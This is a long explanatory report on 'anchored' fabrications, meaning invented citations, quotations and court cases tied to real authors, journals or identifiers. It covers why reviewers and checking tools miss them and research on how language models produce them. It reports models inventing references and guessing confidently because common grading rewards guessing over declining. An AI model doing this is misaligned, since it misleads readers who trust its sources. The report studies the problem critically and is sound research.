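# Why fabrications attached to real people, works and institutions escape human and automated checking

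## What these fabrications are and what a check must establish

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. Given some words, it works out which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until it has a sentence or a page. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models. In *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, a survey of methods for using language models, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) write the probability as P(x; θ), where x is the text and θ is the model's learned settings. The formula has no term for truth, and a model can give a high probability to a fluent but false sentence. Researchers call such output a hallucination.

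This is easy to see in scholarly references, because anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short literature reviews on 42 topics, and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were invented, often by attaching a real author's name to a made-up title. Such references now turn up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 in 2025 alone. The invented references disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent.

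Some scholars find out that an invented citation involves their work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* told Sarah S. Richardson, a professor who had already seen invented citations in her students' work, about one that involved her own.

### References, identifiers and databases

A reference is a bibliography entry that identifies a work the author relied on. It usually gives the work's authors, title, year and venue (the journal or conference where it appeared). Many references also include an identifier, a code that leads to one registered work. Publishers register a DOI (digital object identifier) for most journal articles. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review, gives every paper its own number, such as 2107.13586. A reference to a court decision similarly gives the parties, the court,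 the year, and the volume and page where the opinion appears.

Bibliographic databases are searchable records of published works. Crossref holds the details that publishers file with their DOIs, and OpenAlex also covers works without a Crossref DOI. Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar are search engines for much the same material. All of them have gaps, and İlter (2026) warns in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that workshop papers, theses and technical reports are often missing, so an empty search result does not prove that a work does not exist.

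### Anchored fabrications

An anchored fabrication is an invented work, quotation or court case attached to at least one real person, work, institution or identifier. The real element is called the anchor.

Fabrications are often attached to a real author. One paper at NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences, cites "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2", by N. Nanda, 2023. Neel Nanda is a known researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and he wrote several similar articles that year, but none has this title. The example comes from a list that the detection company GPTZero published in early 2026, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues.

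A reference can also pair a real title with the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) reports a reference to "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" with the correct conference and DOI. The reference lists three people prominent in computing education, none of whom wrote the paper.

A hijacked identifier is a working identifier attached to a reference that describes a different work. Another entry in GPTZero's list credits Alex Wang and four others with a nonexistent paper, "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks", and gives the number arXiv 2107.13586. The entry contains details from two real papers. The number leads to the survey by Liu and colleagues mentioned above, and the name EFL comes from *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, where Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021) gave it to a method for training small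 language models.

The remaining two forms appear in court cases. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were invented, according to the law blog of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The law firm WSHB adds that whole passages were falsely credited to published opinions, so these were invented quotations attached to real sources. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), the cases themselves were invented. A federal court in New York ordered the lawyers to write to each judge they had falsely named as having written one of the six fake opinions. One of these opinions, "Varghese", was attributed to a real court, the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

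İlter's term "chimeric reference" means a reference whose elements are each plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist. "Anchored fabrication" is broader because it also includes quotations and cases and requires only one real element.

### Where the boundaries run

In a total invention, no specific element belongs to anything real. One example from GPTZero's list is "Leveraging large language models for financial forecasting" by J. Smith and A. Patel, in the *International Journal of Financial Technology*. Neither the article nor the journal exists.

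Misprints are harder to separate from fabrications, because people have always made mistakes in bibliographies. GPTZero's staff illustrate the difference with a 2015 article, "Deep learning", by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. They treat "Deep leaning" as a typing mistake, but an author called "Samuel LeCun Jackson" in a journal called *Science & Nature* as a hallucination. Denny and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated only if it contains verifiably false information, so merely leaving out an author does not qualify. They examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's record. In 229 of them, the publisher's data was wrong and the printed paper was correct. Another 225 had real errors in the author field, most often a missing name. After a further search that included references with no matching title, the team confirmed only 30 hallucinated references, in 14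 papers.

Other researchers define fabrication differently. GPTZero treats dropped or added authors and paraphrased titles as signs of AI use. İlter counts a reference as a metadata error, not a fabrication, if it points to an identifiable work but changes the title or an author's name. The same faulty entry could therefore raise one team's fabrication rate but not the other's.

A citation can also correctly identify a real source but misstate what it says. People have long made this mistake. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which sorts such misrepresentations into nine types, reports that one manual review found errors in about a quarter of the citations it checked, and serious errors in 11.9%. A 1993 study put the total above 80%. An invented quotation is a similar misrepresentation, but because it claims to give exact words, a reader can settle the matter by searching for them.

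### Why genuine parts do not make a genuine reference

Someone who gives a reference asserts several things about one work. Write T(w) for "w has this title", A(w) for "w has these authors", V(w) for "w appeared in this venue" and D(w) for "w has this identifier". The reference is correct only if

∃w [T(w) ∧ A(w) ∧ V(w) ∧ D(w)]

that is, if there is a single work w of which all four statements hold. Looking up the parts one at a time establishes something weaker:

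∃w T(w) ∧ ∃w A(w) ∧ ∃w V(w) ∧ ∃w D(w)

The second formula is true if some work has the title, some work has the authors, and so on, even if these are four different works. The first formula implies the second, but not the reverse, so every part of a reference can be genuine while the reference is false.

Morley's *The fake citation landscape* gives a nearly ideal example from biomedicine. The citation's title, journal, year, pages and DOI belong to a 2017 article on fat cells, but the three names listed as its authors, Gofflot, Chartoire and Vasseur, appear together in that order on a 2007 paper about the brain. Morley works for a company that sells citation checking and so has an interest in the problem looking serious, but anyone can confirm this example.

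A citation can be checked in three ways, and treating them as one test causes much confusion. An existence check tests whether a work with this title or identifier can be found. A match check tests whether the title, authors, venue, year and identifier all belong to the same work. *CiteAnchor* (2026), a recent checking system, describes this as whether the details identify one unique real source. A support check tests whether the work says what the citing author attributes to it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) uses similar categories to grade faulty citations in student dissertations, separating works that do not exist, real details blended with invented ones, and accurately described works that do not support the claim.

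| What is wrong | Existence check | Match check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper, real author | Fails on the title | Fails | Nothing to read |
| Real title, wrong authors | Passes | Fails | May pass |
| Hijacked identifier on an invented title | Passes on the identifier, fails on the title | Fails | Fails if someone reads the linked work |
| Invented quotation, real source | Passes | Passes | Fails |
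| Invented case, real court | Fails on the case name | Fails | Nothing to read |
| Misprint | Usually passes | Small discrepancy | Usually passes |
| Real source, misrepresented | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The table assumes that databases are complete and checkers are careful. In practice, an existence check has at least three outcomes: "found", "not found" and "not checked". İlter insists on separating the last two, because a lookup can fail for other reasons, such as a database not responding. A checker that treats every failed lookup as a fabrication will raise false alarms by flagging genuine references as suspect.

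A strict match check produces false alarms too, because databases contain misspelled names and papers change titles between drafts. Designers therefore tend to loosen it, and in doing so they can give up the conjunction. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared model-written references with database records using the score

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

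where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement in year and v the similarity of the venues. A reference that scored 0.85 or more counted as existing. Take an entry from GPTZero's list, "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", credited to Leviathan, Rosenbaum and Petrov. Title, venue and year are right, and only one of the three surnames is. If the overlap counts as one third and everything else as a full match, the score is 0.60 + 0.07 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.87, and the reference passes with two false authors. With all three surnames wrong it would score 0.80 and land in a middle category, "unresolved". Such cases may be uncommon: when the team checked 100 labels by hand, 31 of the 32 "existing" ones were correct. Still, a weighted sum lets a strong title make up for false authors, which a conjunction never does.

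### How many fabrications have an anchor

The most detailed attempt to sort real specimens is by Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, who classified the 100 references in GPTZero's list. They come from 53 papers, each of which three to five expert reviewers had read before NeurIPS accepted it. Ansari gave every reference one main code out of five:

- Total fabrication (66 references): authors, title, venue and identifiers are all inventions, with "zero overlap" with any real work.
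- Partial attribute corruption (27): real and invented details together.
- Identifier hijacking (4): a working identifier that leads to another paper.
- Placeholder hallucination (2): unfilled gaps, such as a missing author's name.
- Semantic hallucination (1): an invented title that suits the field. This is the Nanda reference.

On these figures, most fabricated references are wholly invented, with no real anchor. Ansari concludes that models "default to invention, not corruption", and that searching for each reference would catch most of the fakes.

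Two of Ansari's examples of total fabrication, the large category, do not fit its definition of "zero overlap". One is an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*, which is a real journal. The other, supposedly titled "Mineclip" and credited to Mehdi Azabou and others, has a working arXiv number that leads to an unrelated paper, and Ansari notes this by giving it a second code, hijacking. The researchers who cited it in a NeurIPS paper have since told GPTZero which article they meant, and its first author is in fact Mehdi Azabou.

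The Mineclip reference also closely resembles the EFL reference. For both, GPTZero's checkers found no match for the title or authors, and found that the arXiv number led elsewhere. Ansari classified EFL as hijacking and Mineclip as total fabrication. One person did all the coding, in three days, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

Ansari's headline finding is that all 100 references combine several faults, but the coding procedure guaranteed this result. Every reference received a second code as well as a main one, so none could appear in the results with a single fault. The most common second code, given to 63 references, was semantic hallucination, which describes almost any invented title in a technical paper. In Li, Lin and Ma's *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), each code for a hallucinated citation instead concerns exactly one field, such as the year, so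 that an auditor knows what to correct. Whether fabrications appear to have one fault or several therefore depends partly on the coding scheme.

Ansari's count of hijacked identifiers is doubtful for another reason. Ansari coded 33 of the 100 references as hijacked, four as the main code and 29 as the second, but only 22 of the 100, as GPTZero printed them, include a complete DOI, arXiv number or web address. The checkers recorded 15 arXiv numbers that lead to a paper with a different title. The NeurIPS list therefore does not show hijacking on the scale Ansari reports, though it is common in some settings. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 33 of the model's 35 invented references came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

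GPTZero published its checkers' notes beside each reference, so readers can redo the count under different definitions. A few entries call for judgement, such as the Nanda reference, where the checkers wrote only that the author "may be" Neel Nanda.

| What counts as an anchor | References with one, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ansari's main code is partial corruption, hijacking or semantic hallucination | 32 |
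| A real title, author, identifier or page location in the checkers' notes | 42 |
| Any of these, or a title close to a real one | 54 |
| Any of these, or a real journal or conference | 95 |

Two of the five remaining references cite journals that do not exist, and three have an incomplete arXiv number. The figure of 42 is probably too low for real people, because the checkers compared names with particular papers and did not check whether the people exist. For example, they recorded "no author or title match" for a supposed 2024 paper on memorisation whose listed authors include Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI.

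The figure of 95 is correct under the definition of an anchored fabrication given above, but most people would be more interested in how many of these references borrow something specific. The range from 42 to 54 seems a better estimate of that. A real conference name is a weak anchor because there are only a few large AI conferences, and a model can name one without drawing on any particular paper.

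Denny and colleagues found a similar share using a different method. Of their 30 hallucinated references, 13 matched no publication and 17 combined a real title with false details, which always included at least some of the author names. Here too, "entirely fabricated" references can contain real details. An example printed at the start of their paper matches no publication, but it names a real conference and "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", a garbled reference to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the study's own authors. İlter, with a much smaller sample, classed nine of 13 fabrications in survey papers as chimeric.

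How each team found its examples affects these shares. Denny and colleagues searched for real titles with the wrong authors, so it is unsurprising that they found some. GPTZero's tool flags references that it cannot find online, which favours inventions with no real counterpart. This also weakens Ansari's advice that a simple search would catch most fakes, since the sample consists of references that a search had already failed to find. And 13 of the 100 come from a single paper, so one author or one model has a large effect on the total.

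### The argument to test

Ansari explains why reviewers missed these references by naming three shortcuts a hurried reader might take: the title sounds right for the field, the link works, the names are familiar. A reference with genuine parts would survive all three. The explanation is reasonable, but it is an inference from the references alone. Ansari did not observe any reviewers, and the list contains only fabrications that got through, with no comparison group of ones that reviewers caught. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

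1. Fabricated references, quotations and cases usually contain genuine parts.
2. Genuine parts make people more likely to accept the whole.
3. People and automated tools check the parts, and do not check whether the parts belong together.
4. Therefore the fabrication passes.

The first premise holds easily if a real journal counts as an anchor, but only for about half of the NeurIPS list if the anchor has to be more specific. The second is a claim about psychology, which no bibliography can settle. The third combines a claim about people with a claim about software, and either could be true without the other. It also assumes that somebody checks. If reviewers never look up references, a reference credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe" should get through as easily as a skilful blend of real details. One did get through at NeurIPS, as did a reference whose author was "Firstname Lastname".

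## How models recall some parts of a reference and invent the rest

A language model without a search tool has no catalogue of papers to search, so it writes a reference as it writes any other text, one likely continuation after another. This is why fabricated references often contain real names and journals.

### One token at a time

Researchers call the unit that a model adds at each step a token. A token can be a word, a piece of a surname or a comma. If a reference consists of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, and c is the user's request, the probability of the whole reference is

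P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

so each token depends on the request and on everything before it. In a citation style that puts the authors first, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The topic makes the surnames of people who work on it likely, and the model writes one of them.
2. That surname makes certain initials and co-authors likely.
3. The topic and the names together make certain title words likely. The title can begin like a real one and leave it at any word.
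4. The topic also makes a handful of journals or conferences likely. After the first word of a venue the rest is easy, because thousands of references contain the same name.
5. The volume, pages and identifier come last. Many numbers fit the format, and only one is right.

Nothing in this procedure compares the finished reference with a real paper. Once the model has written a title that belongs to no paper, no list of authors it adds can be correct. It still produces a list, because some names are always more likely than others.

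The parts of a reference are easier to learn than the link between them because the parts occur more often. A well-known researcher's name appears in papers, on conference programmes and in the news. A title appears with all its authors, its volume and its page numbers only where someone has written out the full reference, and many citation styles shorten the author list to one name and "et al.". In the notation used above, the training text contains plenty of evidence that A(w) holds for some works and V(w) for others, but little that both hold for the same w.

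Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a method that sorts customers by how recently, how often and for how much they buy. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", supposedly published in 2010 by P. Chitturi, B. Raghunathan, R. Sciandra and J. Sikora in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. No such article exists, but several of its parts have a real counterpart:

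- Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan published a marketing article together in 2007. The model has their surnames right and their initials wrong.
- "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" is a 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee. The invented title follows it for four words and then departs.
- The journal is real, though the volume and page numbers are inventions.

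Niimi inferred these sources from the resemblance and did not trace them inside the model. The inference is convincing for the title and the pair of surnames but weaker for the journal, because any of the journal's articles could have supplied its name. Niimi's *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, names a different article from the same journal as the likely source.

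### Recall improves with citations

To find out when recall works, Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web access, to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, then looked up all 100 in Google Scholar. Fifteen references were entirely correct. Another 68 referred to a real paper, which Niimi identified mainly by its title, but contained other errors, such as the wrong co-authors or journal. The remaining 17 matched no paper.

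In Niimi's study, 80% of the faulty references were attached to a real paper. Only 42% to 54% of the references in GPTZero's NeurIPS list had any specific real element, but that list consists of references that a search had failed to find, whereas Niimi kept everything the model wrote. Faulty references may therefore include real details more often in what models write than in what detection companies publish.

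Niimi expected the model to do better on papers that appear often in its training text, and used the number of citations as a stand-in for that. A program turned each generated reference and the true record into two lists of numbers and measured the angle between them, with a cosine of 1 for a perfect match. Among 81 of the 83 references to real papers, similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (r = 0.75). The fitted line is

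similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 · ln(citations)

which means that a paper with ten times as many citations scores about 0.2 higher.

A second comparison is less informative than it looks because it includes invented papers, which have no citations. Niimi rated every reference 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy. References with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25, and those with fewer averaged 0.73. The 17 invented papers presumably all fell in the lower half, and without them that half would average about 1.09.

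Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, at about 90 citations, is the midpoint of a fitted S-shaped curve, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from composing references to recalling them. Above the second, at roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduces records almost word for word, according to Niimi. This second threshold comes from the lowest citation count, 1,248, in the region where the scores cluster near 1, rather than from the curve.

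The upper threshold is doubtful because all four references in Niimi's table of typical errors are to papers with more than 2,600 citations. GPT-4.1 credited "Switch Transformers", a 2022 paper by Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, to Shazeer and four people who did not write it. It also produced "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with authors and a journal that belong to a famous paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. No paper has that title, yet the reference scored 0.914 for similarity. Niimi suggests that the model merged several well-known works with similar titles and authors, and offers the analogy of a memory network in which two stored patterns blend into a third.

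Larger tests support the broader idea that frequency matters. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, sent the same requests to 13 models many times and measured how often titles recurred:

stability = 1 − (number of different titles / total number of titles)

For OpenAI's GPT-5, stability was 0.51 among real titles and 0.04 among invented ones. The titles that came back most often belong to very well-known papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compares ten models. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. One would expect this if models trained on similar text recall the same prominent papers and invent the rest.

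Models also fabricate references more often when the work is recent. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a fabrication rate of 74% when models were asked for recent advances and 55% when they were asked for the most influential papers, and all ten models did worse on recent work. In Xu and colleagues' test, 28% of the references dated 2000 were false, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Papers from 2025 had little time to attract citations, and many probably appeared after the models' training text was collected.

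### Which fields go wrong

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, scored the parts of a reference separately and on a much larger scale. They asked nine fairly small open-weight models for a total of 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles and in batches of 5, 10 or 15. A program looked up each reference in OpenAlex, and another model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 verdicts.

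The table gives the percentage correct when the request was for 15 references. Qwen2.5-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best overall.

| Field | Qwen2.5-32B | Range across the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 13.1 | 3.4–13.3 |
| Title | 40.2 | 10.9–40.2 |
| Venue | 38.6 | 12.5–38.6 |
| Year | 40.6 | 21.5–40.6 |
| DOI | 53.5 | 6.4–53.5 |
| Whole reference | 8.0 | 0.4–8.0 |

Authors came last for every model and every length of list. Citation style made almost no difference.

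If 53.5% of Qwen2.5-32B's DOIs were correct but only 40.2% of its titles, at least 13 references in every 100 had a correct DOI and a wrong title. These may be hijacked identifiers, working DOIs that belong to other papers. The checking program started from the DOI whenever there was one, so it could have counted such a DOI as correct and then marked the title wrong for not matching it.

Accuracy also depended on a reference's place in the list. The first two were the most reliable, errors rose sharply at the third, and after that the error rate stayed about level. Chen and colleagues think models use up their best-remembered papers first. If so, someone who checks the first two entries of a generated bibliography and finds them correct will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

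These results differ from Niimi's mostly because of differences in scoring. Niimi concludes that models learn first authors early and years hardly at all, whereas Chen and colleagues find that authors are the least accurate field and years are among the most accurate.

Niimi scored the first author separately and accepted a match of surname and initials. Co-authors counted as correct only if the list matched as far as the model gave it, and they were almost never correct for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Chen and colleagues treat all the authors as one field and don't state their matching rule. If one wrong co-author makes the field wrong, their results are consistent with Niimi's finding that a model often gets a paper's first author right but seldom the others. People also have trouble with full author lists. Niimi's corrected record for the Goodfellow paper has seven authors,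 while Niimi's own bibliography lists eight, including Aaron Courville.

The two studies measured different things about publication years. Niimi found no correlation between citation count and whether the year was correct (r = 0.04), but that correlation doesn't measure how often the year was right. A model that gets 40% of years right for obscure and famous papers alike would show no correlation. A year is also easier to get right by chance than a title, particularly in a young field where most papers are only a few years old.

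Niimi asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record with the year 2023, which may also have caused some of the errors. All four references in the table of typical errors carry that year, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. Niimi also scored individual fields only in the 68 partly wrong references, which leaves out the 15 in which the year was right. An earlier version of Niimi's paper lists the year among the details that the model tended to reproduce accurately. The finding about first authors and co-authors therefore seems sound, but the one about years needs a test with a neutral request.

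### Looking for the error inside the model

If the parts of a reference fail separately, there may be separate traces of this inside the model. Chen and colleagues looked for them with probes. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict something about the text. Here it had to predict whether a field was right or wrong. For a hidden state h, the probe computes

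score = w · h + b

and its training consists of finding values of w and b that give wrong fields higher scores than correct ones.

The team ran finished references back through Qwen2.5-32B, trained one probe for each field, and tested the probes on topics left out of training. They measured the probability that a probe scores a wrong example higher than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The probes reached 0.81 to 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, for example a title probe on authors.

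So Qwen2.5-32B doesn't seem to have one general signal for "this reference is false" that a probe could pick up in any field. This fits the idea that each part of a reference succeeds or fails for its own reasons, but the probes carried over between fields noticeably better in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B. A probe can also succeed without detecting anything like doubt, since an author probe might learn that certain common surnames tend to appear in invented references. None of the probes tested whether the model represents the link between fields, such as whether these authors belong with this title.

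Chen and colleagues then looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity accompanied errors in each field of a reference, and selected between 30 and 224 per field out of nearly 1.8 million. Switching off the title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76% to 83%, and switching off the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same method did not help with years or venues and made hardly any difference to DOIs.

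These gains are small, since each condition involved only about 100 references. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered correct titles to 60%, a surprisingly big loss for so few neurons, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. The advantage over random neurons also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut correct titles to 5%, but it also cut correct author lists to zero and correct DOIs to 2%, which looks more like general damage than a switch for false titles.

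### Why a model guesses

Partial recall doesn't explain why a model fills the gaps instead of leaving them empty. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but most of its references still contained false details.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both training and testing reward guesses. Most of the team work at OpenAI. One of their examples is an anchored fabrication. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, from three universities, and none had the right title or year.

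The first half of the argument concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training text. Suppose that text contains ten statements about birthdays, eight about Einstein's and one about each of two strangers'. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once. This share is called the singleton rate, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing uses it to estimate the chance that the next statement will concern somebody new. About 20% of the time, then, the model will face a birthday it has never seen, and a specific answer will almost always be wrong.

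Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error rate for facts of this kind. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's confidence departs from the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because correcting a mismatch would improve the model's predictions.

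If s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the lower limit with 100 million training examples is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model must get at least 18% of such questions wrong. With one million examples the limit falls to about 8%, and with ten examples it is negative, so it sets no minimum error rate. The simple version of the result, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% errors, is an approximation for very large training sets.

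References resemble birthdays in this respect. Nothing in a title reveals who the third author is, and many papers get few citations.

The other half of the argument is about grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and one may give some. They propose announcing a confidence level t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

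p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and the guess with a 30% chance earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

One objection to this account is that it treats every possible answer as equally likely, while references have patterns. Neel Nanda is far more likely to have written an unfamiliar paper on interpretability than one on fat cells. Such patterns narrow the choice without identifying the right title, so they don't remove the errors. But they explain why the guess includes a real name and suits the field, which a limit on the number of errors does not explain.

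Another objection is that a model need not follow the frequencies in its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid hallucinations, at least in an earlier and simpler version of the theory. Hallucination there depends on "innovation", the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, and more training data alone cannot prevent this.

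Their proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. These assumptions fit ordinary prose poorly, because most of its sentences are new and many are true. They fit references better, because a title that a model has never seen and puts together itself is nearly always false. A model could avoid most fabrications by giving only references it had seen in full, but it would have to withhold many that it recalls only in part.

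The claim about grading has less support than the mathematics. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing scores better than declining to answer under the usual rules, but they did not compare models trained under different rules. Other parts of training could have a similar effect. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that, without internet access, models released in 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba gave far more references than their 2025 predecessors, including more fake ones. It suggests that developers now train models to search and cite sources, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool. This is also a conjecture. A familiar name in the question also seems to affect whether a model answers or declines.

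### How often models fabricate references from memory

The best-known fabrication rates come from Walters and Wilder's 2023 test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. More recent tests of models without search give very different results, partly because they count different things as false.

| Test | Models | Share of references counted as false | What counts as false |
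|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55% and 18% | The work does not exist |
| Niimi, 2026 | GPT-4.1 | 17% | No matching paper |
| Same references | GPT-4.1 | 85% | Any error |
| Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 13 models released from December 2024 to September 2025 | 15–95% | No closely matching title |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 2026 | Ten small and mid-sized commercial models | 11–57%, or 9–24% with a looser match | Low combined score for title, authors and year |
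| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Nine fairly small open models, 15 references per request | 92–99.6% | Any error |

The test by Xu and colleagues covers the best-known models. With search switched off, the fabrication rate was 15% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 43% for GPT-5, 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The average over all 13 models was 53%. The true share of faulty references must be higher, because the team compared only titles. A real title with the wrong authors passed, as most of Niimi's 68 partly wrong references would have. But the team also asked for an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer, so a model could not decline without disobeying the instructions.

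*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that 11% to 57% of references were false, which is probably too high for the references it covers. The study counted a reference as real only if it scored at least 80 out of 100, and many scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search looked up 75 of these and found that 71 were genuine. Counting every reference that scored 65 to 79 as real lowers the range to 9–24%. The web search results also weaken the study's conclusion that models mostly distort real papers and that only 6% of the false references are outright inventions. The largest group of supposed distortions, 58% of the total, consists of these same references, most of which were probably correct.

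A different problem is that the range seems to include a task in which the models only had to choose papers from a list, which makes it too low as a measure of recall from memory. The rates for recent and influential papers are 74% and 55%, but the study's overall average is 42%, so the average must also cover some other kind of request.

Newer models are not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45% to 11% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's got worse, from 49% for Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. With the looser match, the differences are smaller but in the same direction. In *ResearchMath-14K*, the share of fake references did not rise with every new model, but the number in each answer did, because the newer models cited much more.

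None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from a related task, naming real software packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five recent models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named, about the same as the best models of 2024. Search doesn't fully prevent fabrication either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models with access to real search results still made up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they gave.

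How people ask for references also matters. The prompt in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* told models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. The models gave no references in a control condition, so the study concludes that they fabricate references in response to being asked for them. But the control instructions explicitly forbade references, so this result doesn't show what a model does when a user leaves the choice to it.

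## Why a familiar name makes a model answer instead of declining

A chatbot may name a paper or decline to, depending on whose paper the user asks for. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their own team, the model apologised and gave no title. The team's report, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), attributes both replies to one mechanism, in which a familiar name switches off the model's tendency to decline.

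### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

A model recognises an entity, such as a person or a film, if the name sets off internal activity that unfamiliar names do not. To state correctly which paper Karpathy wrote, the model must also supply the right object (the title) for the subject (Karpathy) and the relation (wrote). Recognition concerns only the subject, so a model can recognise Karpathy and still get the title wrong.

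Researchers tend to measure whether a model recognises a name by testing what it knows about it. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about thousands of people and things, and counted a name as recognised only if the reply contained a specific, true fact that the question did not give away. This stops a model from getting credit for bluffing, but it misses the case that matters here, where a name is familiar to the model but the model can't give a correct fact about it.

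Asking a model how well it recognises a name is no substitute for checking its record on that name. Li and Shi also asked models which of two names they recognised better. Each model's choices correlated with how widely known a name was across the whole panel (about 0.6), but hardly at all with the model's own record (about 0).

### The experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues work with features, patterns of internal activity that each respond to a concept people can put a label on. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features, and traced which ones strengthened or weakened others as it processed a question. Their account runs as follows:

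1. Any conversation between a user and the assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts out inclined to decline.
2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that inclination.
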